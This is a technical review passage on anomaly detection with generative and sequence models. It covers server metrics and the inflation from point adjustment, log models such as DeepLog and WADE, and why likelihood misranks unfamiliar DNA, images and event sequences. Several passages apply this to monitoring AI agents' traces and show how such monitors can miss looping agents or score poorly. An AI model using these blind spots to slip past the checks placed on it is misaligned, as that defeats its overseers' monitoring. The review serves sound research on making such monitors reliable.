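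Newer robot monitors use other kinds of model but still judge movement in context. *RC-NF* (2026) uses a normalizing flow, a network with invertible layers that can compute a likelihood exactly. It takes the robot's state as an additional input and scores, in real time, how far the arm and the object stray from the normal path for the task. It is still unclear how well such monitors work on tasks they were not trained on. *RoboVAD* (2026) tests several families of detectors on almost 621,000 video frames of robot arms, with 1,570 marked anomalies, and includes separate tests for unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar types of failure. It concludes that robotic manipulation still needs more robust detectors that generalise better.

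## Server metrics and system logs: how much of the reported success was real

A server reports dozens of numbers every minute, including processor load, memory use, disk activity and network traffic. Its operators want an alarm when the usual relationships among these numbers change. Researchers have often reported F1 scores around 0.9 for detectors that do this, but much of that success comes from the rule they used to count hits.

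### OmniAnomaly

The standard example is OmniAnomaly, which Su, Liu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Robust anomaly detection for multivariate time series through stochastic recurrent neural network*. It is a per-step variational recurrent model with GRUs in the encoder and decoder, and it works on windows of 100 time steps. Unlike STORN and the VRNN, it links each latent vector directly to the one before it, in essence by a linear rule with Gaussian noise:

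zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + noise

The reasoning is that a server's underlying condition changes gradually, so its latent vector at any minute should be roughly predictable from the one a minute earlier.

OmniAnomaly also replaces the encoder's usual Gaussian with a more flexible distribution. It passes the latent samples through a series of planar normalizing flows, invertible steps of the form

f(z) = z + u tanh(w·z + b)

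where u, w and b are learned. Each step stretches or squeezes the distribution along one direction, and several in a row can give it bends or more than one peak.

The anomaly score is the reconstruction probability of the current readings. It breaks down into one contribution per metric, so an operator can see whether memory or network traffic caused the alarm. Su and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 0.89 for these explanations.

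To set the threshold, OmniAnomaly uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions. The program first picks a provisional threshold that only a small share of the training scores fall below, for instance 0.5%. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which these scores fall short follow approximately a generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale β and a shape γ that the program estimates. It then computes the threshold that only a share q of normal scores should fall below:

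threshold = provisional threshold − (β/γ) × [(qN/n)^(−γ) − 1]

Here N is the number of training scores and n is the number below the provisional threshold. Suppose N is 25,000, n is 125, β is 10 and γ is 0.1. With q = 0.0001, the value used for the servers, qN/n is 0.02 and the final threshold is about 48 units below the provisional one. A week has 10,080 minutes, so this q should produce about one false alarm per server per week if future normal data resemble the training data.

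Su and colleagues tested the model on three datasets. Two contain NASA telemetry, one from a soil-moisture satellite (SMAP) and the other from a Mars rover (MSL). They collected the third, the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), from 28 machines at an Internet company. It covers five weeks and 38 metrics per machine. They used the first half for training and the second for testing. According to the documentation of the *OmniAnomaly* code, 13.1% of the test data is anomalous for SMAP, 10.7% for MSL and 4.2% for SMD.

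OmniAnomaly's overall F1 score was 0.86, which was 0.09 above the best competing method. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) reprints the original results for SMD alone. OmniAnomaly scored 0.886 and Park and colleagues' feeding-robot detector scored 0.784, although the precision and recall printed beside the second figure would give 0.748. OmniAnomaly reached 0.962 with the threshold that worked best on the test data.

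### Credit for a whole interval

These scores all depend on point adjustment. Server anomalies usually last for a while, and the labels mark every minute of them. Under point adjustment, a detector that flags at least one minute of a labelled interval gets credit for the whole interval. Each flagged minute outside the labelled intervals still counts as a false positive.

As *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, the rule's inventors sensibly reasoned that an operator who receives one alarm during an anomaly can look at the surrounding data and find the rest. But the rule can inflate a detector's score. Suppose 1,000 minutes of data contain one 100-minute anomaly, and a detector flags two minutes of the anomaly and ten scattered normal minutes.

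| Counting rule | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every minute separately | 2 | 10 | 98 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Point adjustment | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Every anomaly as one event | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

An operator with this detector would get ten false alarms for one real anomaly, yet the adjusted precision is 0.91.

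A program that ignores the data can do nearly as well. If it flags each minute with a probability of 2%, it will raise about 18 false alarms in the 900 normal minutes. It has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one minute of the anomaly, and when it does, its adjusted F1 score is about 0.92. With a ten-minute anomaly the chance would be only 18%, so the rule helps random flagging most when anomalies are long. Anomalies in SMD last 90 minutes on average, and the longest lasts 3,161. Flagging any one minute of the longest counts as detecting more than a tenth of all the anomalous minutes in the dataset.

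Kim and colleagues tried this on real benchmarks in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). Under point adjustment, random scores beat every published method on four of five datasets. On the fifth, SMD, they reached an F1 of 0.804, well short of the 0.944 reported for OmniAnomaly, so guessing does not explain all of OmniAnomaly's success on servers. But Kim and colleagues also found that untrained networks with random weights did about as well as published methods, even without point adjustment. An untrained network's output probably has little to do with its input. If so, its reconstruction error mostly measures how large the readings are, which seems to be enough to match published methods on some of these benchmarks.

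Some engineers defend a version of the rule. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark designed around industrial monitoring, still requires only one alarm per anomaly but counts each anomaly as a single event however long it lasts, as in the last row of the table. This seems to fit the rule's original motive better, because an operator also experiences a long outage as one event. Other researchers give credit for the interval only if the detector flags it within the first few time steps, or only if the detector flags a minimum share of the interval. In the example above, a minimum share of 20% would leave the F1 score at 0.04.

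Replacing the rule has not completely solved the problem. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, fed random scores to the newer measures on 250 series that contain one anomaly each. How often a random detector came within 10% of the best of six real ones depended mainly on how many attempts it had. The real detectors were all fairly simple methods, such as nearest neighbours and principal component analysis.

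| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliation F1 (closeness in time to the anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The AUROC of a random ranking is 0.5 on average, but with only one anomaly per series it varies a lot, and somebody who tries often enough will get a high value. Researchers who train a network from several random starting points and report the best run benefit from the same effect. The precision–recall area of a random ranking stays close to the base rate, which was typically 0.34% in these series, so repeated attempts gain little. Lyu therefore recommends reporting single runs and using precision–recall measures. One of these, VUS-PR, is already the recommended main measure in TSB-AD, a large benchmark from 2024. It combines the precision–recall areas obtained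 with different tolerances around the edges of an anomaly. A wider tolerance also makes a chance hit more likely, so *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes subtracting the score that a random detector would get.

### Easy datasets and simple competitors

Better metrics don't fix flaws in the datasets. Wu and Keogh argued in 2021 that the popular benchmarks, including the NASA and server data, gave an illusion of progress. Many of the anomalies are so trivial that one line of code finds them. In some series, anomalies are unrealistically dense, which makes them easier to guess. Some labels are wrong, so a detector can lose points for a correct answer. Many recordings end when the system breaks down, so a detector can gain points just by favouring the end of the series. Wu and Keogh's alternative was the collection that Lyu used,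 in which every series has exactly one anomaly, often an artificial one.

Alves and colleagues provide the most direct check on OmniAnomaly. They ran the original code 100 times on each of the 28 servers and compared it with two simple scores. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) and treats each minute independently. The other, even simpler, standardises the 38 metrics, averages them, and takes the absolute value, so it is high when the server as a whole is unusually busy or idle. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the servers, once with the extreme-value threshold and once with the best threshold in hindsight.

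| Score | Adjusted, extreme-value threshold | Adjusted, best threshold | Unadjusted, extreme-value threshold | Unadjusted, best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.746 | 0.933 | 0.188 | 0.312 |
| PCA | 0.594 | 0.930 | 0.245 | 0.485 |
| Average of the metrics | 0.567 | 0.886 | 0.217 | 0.414 |

OmniAnomaly has a clear lead only in the first column, where the threshold settings came from its own code, which may have helped it. With the best threshold and point adjustment, PCA matches it and the plain average scores a little lower. Without point adjustment, PCA and the plain average both score higher than OmniAnomaly.

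The unadjusted figures understate OmniAnomaly's usefulness a little, because every unflagged minute of an anomaly counts as a miss, and an operator may not care about that. On average it flagged only about a fifth of each anomaly's length. The number of separate alarms is more worrying. With the extreme-value threshold, OmniAnomaly raised an average of 147 alarms per server, and only 47 of them fell inside a labelled anomaly. One server alone accounted for more than 1,500. According to the theory behind the threshold, the test period of about two and a half weeks should have produced two or three false alarms per server, but there were about 100. Either normal behaviour changed between the two halves of the recording or the labels miss many anomalies, and probably both to some extent. The code also rescales the test data by their own minimum and maximum, which would not be available in advance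 during live monitoring.

Averages also hide large differences between servers. With the extreme-value threshold and point adjustment, OmniAnomaly scored above 0.80 on three machines where PCA scored close to zero, but PCA scored far higher on another machine. The average is therefore little help to an operator choosing a method for one particular server.

Ding, Sun and Zhao (2023) defend deep models in *MST-GAT*, arguing that the sensors in a real system depend on each other in complicated, nonlinear ways that a simple combination of single-sensor scores misses. They accept that reconstruction models such as OmniAnomaly do badly on periodic signals, so they propose a larger model that combines a VAE with a network that predicts the next value and learns which sensors are related. They report that it achieved the highest F1 score and AUROC on all four of their benchmarks.

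The results on SMD don't refute this argument. If an average of 38 numbers comes close to the best score, the dataset can't show whether a more complex model would be worth using on harder anomalies, and Alves and colleagues conclude much the same. For the same reason, a high score on SMD was never good evidence for the complex model.

Results on spacecraft data are more mixed. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used data from two European Space Agency missions. The labels separate 149 anomalies from 691 rare but normal events, a distinction most benchmarks don't make. For the first mission, whose signals are stable, they used a non-variational LSTM autoencoder. For the second, whose signals jump between distinct operating modes, they used clustering and a measure of local density.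 They retrained both every month on the previous month's data and tested them on the next month's.

Counted by event, the autoencoder had a precision of 0.85 on the first mission and found 41% of the anomalies. Clustering, used on the second, had a precision of 0.72 and found 62%. An earlier industrial system did much worse than the autoencoder on the first mission and much better than clustering on the second, though with a different split of the data. Generic detectors of either type did poorly in preliminary tests. Alcarria and colleagues chose the model for each mission after analysing its complete data, including the anomalies, so an operator at the start of a mission could not have chosen the same way. Still, the autoencoder was useful on one mission, and its reported precision does not come from point adjustment.

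### Logs as sequences of events

Servers also write logs, which are closer to the traces of AI agents than numeric metrics are. A typical line might record that the server received block 17, of size 4,096, from a certain address. A parser removes the variable parts and keeps the type of event, here "received block". The log then becomes a sequence of event types from a fixed list, much like an agent's trace reduced to the names of the tools it called.

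DeepLog, which Du, Li and colleagues published in 2017, treats such a sequence as a language. An LSTM trained only on normal logs takes the most recent event types and estimates how likely each type on the list is to come next. It has no latent variable and does not reconstruct its input. DeepLog raises an alarm when the next event is not among the g most probable types, where the operator chooses g. Suppose that after "open file" the model gives "read" a probability of 0.60, "write" 0.30, "close" 0.09 and "delete" 0.01. With g = 3, a deletion sets off the alarm and the other three events pass.

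The rule is easy to understand, but it uses only each event's rank. When 30 different events are about equally likely, it flags most of them, although none is surprising. It also accepts the second most likely event even when the most likely one has a probability of 0.999. A threshold on the log-probability would avoid the second problem, but it could still flag normal events when many are possible. A separate part of DeepLog checks the values that the parser removed, such as sizes and delays, because an event of the right type can still have a strange value.

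LogBERT (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) replaces the LSTM with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It hides some of the events in a sequence and predicts them from the events on both sides. It flags the whole sequence if too many of the hidden events are missing from its lists of likely candidates. A second training objective pulls the vectors that represent normal sequences towards a common centre. Because LogBERT uses later events to judge earlier ones, it suits finished sequences better than live ones. Researchers have since tried it on the logs of AI agents.

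Both methods did well on the standard log datasets, which come from a distributed file system and several supercomputers, but these datasets have the same weakness as the server metrics. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger reviewed them in 2023 and found that many of the anomalies are event types that never occur in normal logs, or sequences of unusual length. Simple checks for these detect a large share of the anomalies, and most of the anomalies do not involve an unusual order of events. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the normal order of events, which is the reason for using a sequence model.

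### WADE: one program, one model

A more recent system, *WADE* (Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda, 2026), was tested on attacks that do change the order of events. It monitors programs in WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled code written in languages such as C. WebAssembly isolates a program from the rest of the computer but lacks several of the usual protections inside the program. An attacker can, for example, send an input that overflows a buffer and makes the program call functions in an order its developers never intended. If the normal order is "authenticate", "validate", "process", an attack may go straight from "authenticate" to "process", a wrong transition between two legitimate functions.

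WADE records every function call and feeds the sequence to an LSTM, which predicts the next function from all the previous ones. Like DeepLog, WADE is a predictor with no variational part. The score at each step is the negative log-probability of the function that the program called. The basic rule raises an alarm if one score exceeds the 99.99th percentile of scores on normal runs, two in a row exceed the 99.95th, or three in a row exceed the 99.9th. WADE runs four versions of this rule, with stricter and looser thresholds, and combines their results in a weighted vote whose weights change during the run. A function that never appeared in training gets a probability close to zero and normally triggers an alarm at once.

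Campestrini and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 67 programs, on 600 to 2,000 harmless runs per program. The test runs were real executions in a browser, and 7 to 10% of them were working attacks. WADE detected every attack and flagged 0.42% of the harmless runs, with an average precision of 96.9%.

The programs are less varied than their number suggests. Seven came from earlier security research, and the language model Claude Opus 4 wrote the other 60 as variants of six of these, leaving the vulnerable code unchanged. Campestrini and colleagues also left out attacks that do not affect the sequence of calls, such as those that only corrupt stored data, so the perfect recall applies only to attacks that WADE had a chance of detecting. They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and builds an attack from transitions that also occur in normal runs.

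Their comparison with a simpler method is also hard to rely on. A Markov chain, which predicts each call from the previous call alone, detected only 7.1% of the attacks, and they take this as proof that the LSTM's longer memory is necessary. But the chain also flagged 17.1% of the harmless runs, so it did worse than flagging runs at random. Its reported precision of 50% is inconsistent with those two rates if fewer than one run in ten was an attack, although averaging over programs might explain the mismatch. A baseline this poor may have had a badly chosen threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much of WADE's success depends on using a neural network.

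Campestrini and colleagues openly discuss the effect of the base rate. If one run in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 19%, or about four false alarms for every attack correctly flagged.

All the false alarms in the test occurred because the training scripts had missed some legitimate paths through the program. That problem is easier to fix here than on a ship or in a data centre. A compiled program has a fixed list of functions, only 59 in the paper's smallest example, and its code limits which of them can follow which. Its developers can generate as many normal runs as they like by feeding it new inputs, including ones that trigger its error messages. They will still miss some paths in a large program with many kinds of input, but each false alarm reveals a path they can add to the training data. Normal behaviour doesn't drift with the season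 or the workload as it does for fishing boats and servers, because the set of possible paths changes only when somebody changes the code. The developers can then rerun the scripts and retrain the model.

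## DNA sequences: when unfamiliar data looks more probable

DeepLog and WADE both rely on a model of normal sequences giving abnormal ones a lower probability, as do VRAE scores that use the likelihood or a bound on it. DNA is a good test of this assumption because biologists know which organism a sequence came from, and the assumption did poorly in that test.

### Known and unknown bacteria

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to make it safer to identify bacteria from their DNA, for instance in the blood of a patient with sepsis. A classifier trained on known bacteria assigns every sequence to one of them, sometimes with high confidence, but an estimated 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. Ren and colleagues therefore looked for a score that picks out sequences from a different source than the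 training data, called out-of-distribution data.

Ren and colleagues built a dataset of bacterial DNA and split the classes of bacteria by when biologists discovered them. They used ten classes discovered before 2011 for training, sixty discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning, and another sixty discovered later for the final test. They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 bases (the letters A, C, G and T) and drew 100,000 fragments per class.

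The model was an LSTM that predicts each base from all the previous ones. Like DeepLog, it has no latent variable and does not reconstruct its input, so it is not a VRAE. However, it computes the log-likelihood exactly, by summing the log-probabilities of the 250 bases, so the result cannot be due to a loose bound or a noisy estimate.

The likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626, so the unfamiliar fragment had the higher likelihood in about 37% of random pairs. At 80% recall, the false-positive rate was 66%.

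Ren and colleagues traced much of the problem to GC-content, the share of a fragment's bases that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. Suppose a model has learned only that G and C each have a probability of 0.3, and A and T each have a probability of 0.2. An average training fragment, with 60% G and C, gets a log-likelihood of −341.5. A fragment from an unknown species with 70% G and C gets −331.4, so it looks more normal than the average training fragment, whatever the order of its bases.

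### Dividing out the background

Their remedy treats each fragment as a mixture of background, such as overall composition, and patterns specific to the known bacteria. They trained a second LSTM of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, in which a random 10 to 20% of the bases had changed to other letters. The corruption destroys many of the specific patterns but leaves the composition roughly as it was. The new score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

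log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ the background model. If both models have learned the same composition, the advantage of about 10 units in the example above appears in both terms and cancels. What remains depends on how much the specific patterns help to predict the fragment.

The ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755 and cut the false-positive rate at 80% recall to 47%. The best competing methods, which used classifier outputs, reached an AUROC of about 0.70. Detection worked better for bacteria that were genetically further from the known ones. Still, an unfamiliar fragment looked more normal than a familiar one in about a quarter of pairs.

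The method requires a second model and a choice of corruption rate. Ren and colleagues tuned the rate on the unfamiliar bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, which gave them an advantage over an operator who has no anomalies to tune on. They also show that simulated anomalies can replace real ones for tuning. The cancellation works only if the two models capture the background equally well.

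### A stronger version in images

A year earlier, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) had reported a more extreme failure. The researchers trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models were a VAE, a normalizing flow called Glow, and a network that predicts each pixel from the previous ones. All three assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

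For Glow, the average negative log-likelihood was 3.46 bits per colour value on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model's density for a typical house number was higher by a factor of about 2^3,300. The failure occurs in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood.

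The house-number result is worse than the DNA result. The unfamiliar bacteria still tended to have a slightly lower likelihood, so low likelihood was a weak but correct sign of unfamiliar data. With the house numbers, a detector would do better by flagging the images with the highest likelihood than the lowest.

Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for a simplified kind of flow, data can get a higher likelihood than the training data by varying less around a similar average. Ren and colleagues found an image counterpart to GC-content in the share of black pixels. When they trained a pixel-by-pixel model on pictures of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits, the likelihood closely followed this share, which is higher in digits. Their likelihood ratio worked far better here than on DNA, raising the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994.

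### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

The same effect appears in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a process produces event A with probability 0.8 and event B with probability 0.2, independently at each step, and a model has learned these numbers exactly. A sequence of 100 steps with k Bs has a log-likelihood of

(100 − k) log 0.8 + k log 0.2 = −22.3 − 1.39k

An average sequence has 20 Bs and a log-likelihood of −50.0. The most probable sequence is 100 As in a row, with a log-likelihood of −22.3. It is about a trillion times as probable as any particular sequence with 20 Bs. But about 5 × 10²⁰ sequences have 20 Bs and only one has none, so the process produces exactly 20 Bs about one time in ten and no Bs about once in five billion.

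If the events are an AI agent's tool calls, 100 As could come from an agent stuck in a loop, calling the same tool each time. A one-sided test, which flags only low likelihoods, rates this agent as more normal than any agent working properly.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, use a formula that shows when this happens. If P is the distribution of normal data, Q that of the anomalies, and the model matches P perfectly, then

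average log-likelihood of normal data − average log-likelihood of anomalies = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is the entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. For the loop, the divergence is 22.3, H(Q) is zero because the sequence never varies, and H(P) is 50.0. The difference is 22.3 + 0 − 50.0 = −27.7, so the anomaly has the higher likelihood. In general, anomalies have a higher likelihood on average than normal data if their entropy is lower by more than the divergence between the two. For this loop, the gap also grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

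Information theorists call the sequences whose log-likelihood lies close to the average the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to flag whatever lies outside it, on either side:

|−log p(x) − H(P)| > ε

They estimate H(P) as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, and set ε by resampling held-back normal data. In the example, ε = 15, so a sequence triggers an alarm if its log-likelihood is below −65 or above −35. Fewer than 1% of normal sequences fall outside these limits.

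| 100-step sequence | Log-likelihood | One-sided test (below −65) | Two-sided test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Bs in random places | −50.0 | passes | passes |
| 50 Bs in random places | −91.6 | flagged | flagged |
| A repeated 100 times | −22.3 | passes | flagged |
| AAAAB repeated 20 times | −50.0 | passes | passes |

The two-sided test catches the simple loop but misses the one in the last row, because AAAAB contains exactly the usual share of Bs. The test also needs a fairly long sequence. More than one in ten normal sequences of ten steps consist only of As, so no test could flag all-A sequences of that length without many false alarms. A recurrent model might do better than this example suggests if it has learned that long repetitions are rare. But it might also have learned that a repeated call usually leads to another, which would make a loop look normal.

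A single image often gave the typicality test too little information, so Nalisnick and colleagues mostly applied it to batches of images from the same source. With a VAE trained on pictures of clothes, the test flagged 37% of batches of two handwritten digits and 94% of batches of ten. A long sequence can act like a batch, because averaging over its many steps removes some of the noise. But a larger batch doesn't help when the likelihoods of normal and unfamiliar data coincide. The pixel-by-pixel model trained on clothes gave similar likelihoods to images of printed letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25.

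The loop in the last row of the table illustrates the criticism in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that most remedies reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers and discard the rest. Density-of-states estimation goes a little further by checking whether a combination of several statistics is common among normal data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares it with plain likelihood and typicality on recordings of brain activity. In the two-event example, the number of switches between A and B could be a second statistic. But the AAAAB loop has 39 switches, and normal sequences average about 32, give or take several, so the combined check would probably still miss the loop.

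Researchers still disagree about how much typicality explains. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists two rival explanations: errors in the learned density, and low-level features that dominate the likelihood and look alike across datasets. All three explanations can be partly right, since the two-event model fails even without estimation error, and real networks have plenty of it. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute part of the problem to the standard normal prior, which has a single peak even when the data fall into separate groups. When they gave VAEs and flows a prior with several peaks, the likelihood of unfamiliar images fell. But they had to assign the training images to peaks beforehand, using labels or clustering, and they used only small subsets of the data because the full sets would have needed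 too many clusters.

### Complexity and regret

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, noticed that simple images almost always get high likelihoods. They took images of random noise and made them progressively smoother, and the likelihood rose at each stage. To correct for this, they compress the input with an ordinary lossless program, such as PNG for images, and subtract the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both measured in bits:

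S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S indicates an anomaly. The score is also a likelihood ratio, but it uses a general-purpose compressor instead of Ren and colleagues' background model, so it requires no extra training.

In the two-event example, the model needs 32 bits to encode 100 As. If a compressor can describe the sequence in 10 bits, S = 22. An ordinary sequence takes about 72 bits under the model, and no compressor can use fewer on average, so its S is typically zero or negative. The AAAAB loop also takes 72 bits under the model, but a compressor that exploits the repetition might need only 15. The complexity score can therefore detect the loop, which the typicality test misses, provided the compressor works well on such short inputs.

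On images, the correction raised Glow's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped much less when the unfamiliar images were about as complex as the training data. For a pixel-by-pixel model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other kinds of object, only from 0.526 to 0.535.

Neither Ren nor Serrà and their colleagues tried their corrections on VAEs. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, did so and found serious failures. They proposed a score of their own that makes use of the VAE's encoder. For each new input, they keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, by gradient steps, until the ELBO for this one input is as high as possible. The likelihood regret is the improvement:

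regret(x) = ELBO(x) with the adjusted encoder − ELBO(x) with the original encoder

The original encoder should already be nearly optimal for inputs like those in training, so their regret is small. Regret should be larger for unfamiliar inputs because the encoder wasn't trained on them, which leaves more room for improvement. The table shows the AUROC of each score for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

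| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity (PNG) | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Faces | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| A single flat colour | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |

The complexity correction makes the VAE much worse at detecting noise, which plain likelihood detects perfectly. According to Xiao and colleagues, a VAE's likelihoods differ less between datasets than those of other models, because its narrow code forces it to ignore detail. The likelihood therefore drops only modestly on noise, and L(x), which is large because noise is hard to compress, outweighs that drop. Ignoring detail also weakens the contrast between the main model and the background model, which may explain why the likelihood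 ratio does so badly on house numbers.

Regret is the only score in the table that does not fail badly on any dataset, but it is far from reliable on faces, whose textures resemble those in CIFAR-10. Computing it takes up to 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the decoder as well as the encoder, the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.195, because a flexible decoder can adapt to any single input.

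Regret measures how badly the encoder fits an input, not how improbable the input is. In the one-dimensional model used earlier to compare the four scores, the encoder is perfect everywhere, so x = 5 would have zero regret even though it lies almost five standard deviations from the mean. Regret detects unfamiliar data to the extent that a real encoder fits such data badly. Xiao and colleagues tested regret only on images, so their results don't show how a VRAE's encoder would behave on event sequences.

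### Why a perfect model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model of the data would have this problem, so better training would not cure it. They reason that an invertible change of representation loses no information, so it should not change which cases are anomalous. It does change the densities, because stretching an axis spreads the same probability over a longer interval.

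Suppose the logarithm of a server's response time in seconds follows a standard normal distribution, and we want to know whether a response time of 0.1 seconds or 3 seconds is more unusual.

| Response time | Density of the logarithm | Density in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.028 | 0.282 |
| 3 seconds | 0.218 | 0.073 |

The fast response looks more anomalous on the logarithmic scale, but the slow one looks more anomalous in seconds. Both columns are exactly right, so no amount of data or training can determine which ranking to use.

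Le Lan and Dinh prove more general versions of this. For any continuous distribution with positive density everywhere on a convex region, some invertible transformation makes the density uniform, so every point gets the same score. The typicality test then fails too, because every point's score equals the average. Other transformations can produce almost any ranking of the points. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

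The proofs apply to continuous data. For events from a fixed list, the probabilities depend on how the events are divided into types. If a log parser treats "search" as one type with a probability of 0.3, each search lowers a run's log-likelihood by 1.2. If the parser has a separate type for each of ten equally common search sites, each search lowers it by 3.5, and a run with many searches looks much less probable. Le Lan and Dinh make a similar point about dividing text into tokens.

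A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of representation affects both in the same way. But choosing the second density means guessing what anomalies look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio from Bayes' rule. The probability that x comes from a different source depends on p(x | different source) / p(x), so p(x) alone is not enough to calculate it.

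They illustrate this with normal data from a Gaussian centred at 0 and anomalies from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact model of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model centred far to the left gives 0.92, because it ranks points by how far to the right they lie, which is the best rule for these anomalies. If the anomalies were centred at −2, the wrong model would do far worse than chance. Li, Lu and colleagues also found the effect in practice. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the internal features of an image classifier, and detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse.

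Plain likelihood also assumes something about how anomalies are distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the best possible detector if anomalies are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. In the two-event example, A and B would be equally common in such anomalies, as in the second row of the typicality table, and the one-sided test catches those easily. The assumption fails for loops, which are about as far from uniform as a sequence can be.

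### Where plain likelihood works

These arguments show that likelihood isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it fails in practice. Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. It reached an average AUROC of 0.858, ahead of all 13 competing detectors, and fell below 0.5 on only one dataset. Plain likelihood also did better overall than the typicality test, although *LACToS* (2026) describes typicality as more effective for whole images, especially in high dimensions.

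Kim, Phee and Yoon attribute the difference to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. When they reduced images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-100 photographs rose from 0.084 to 0.349, still worse than guessing. Sequences of events probably lie between tables and images. A trace of several hundred steps has many dimensions, and each step usually depends on the ones before it.

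Their definition of the failure is also lenient, because it requires most competing detectors to do much better on the same data. A dataset on which every detector fails doesn't count. They found no such failure on text embeddings either, yet the flow's AUROC ranged from 0.50 on film reviews to 0.76 on news articles. A monitor that scores embedded text from agent traces could therefore avoid the reversal seen in images and still be of little use.

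*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes a remedy for images that relies less on the likelihood itself. The detector compares each image with stored normal examples and adds more noise the less similar it is to them. The noise raises the entropy of unfamiliar images, which lowers their likelihood. This method needs no retraining, but it does need the stored examples and a good measure of similarity. It still works when the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with the stored examples.

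### Two ways in which reconstruction fails

A VRAE that scores sequences by reconstruction can fail for other reasons, the first being that it rebuilds anomalies well too. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly rebuild anomalies far from all normal data. The paper proves this for linear networks, like the one that rebuilt (30, 30), and shows it experimentally for nonlinear ones.

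The review *Machine Learning* (2025) adds that with a large enough code and a flexible enough network, the encoder and decoder together approach the identity function, which returns any input unchanged. VAEs can also reconstruct unfamiliar data. Xiao and colleagues trained VAEs only on CIFAR-10 and found that they reconstructed images of house numbers surprisingly well.

This differs from the likelihood failure, which can occur even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. With copying, the full ELBO may still reveal the anomaly, as it did for x = 5. A smaller code makes copying harder, but the model then also reconstructs normal data less accurately, which makes anomalies harder to distinguish from normal data.

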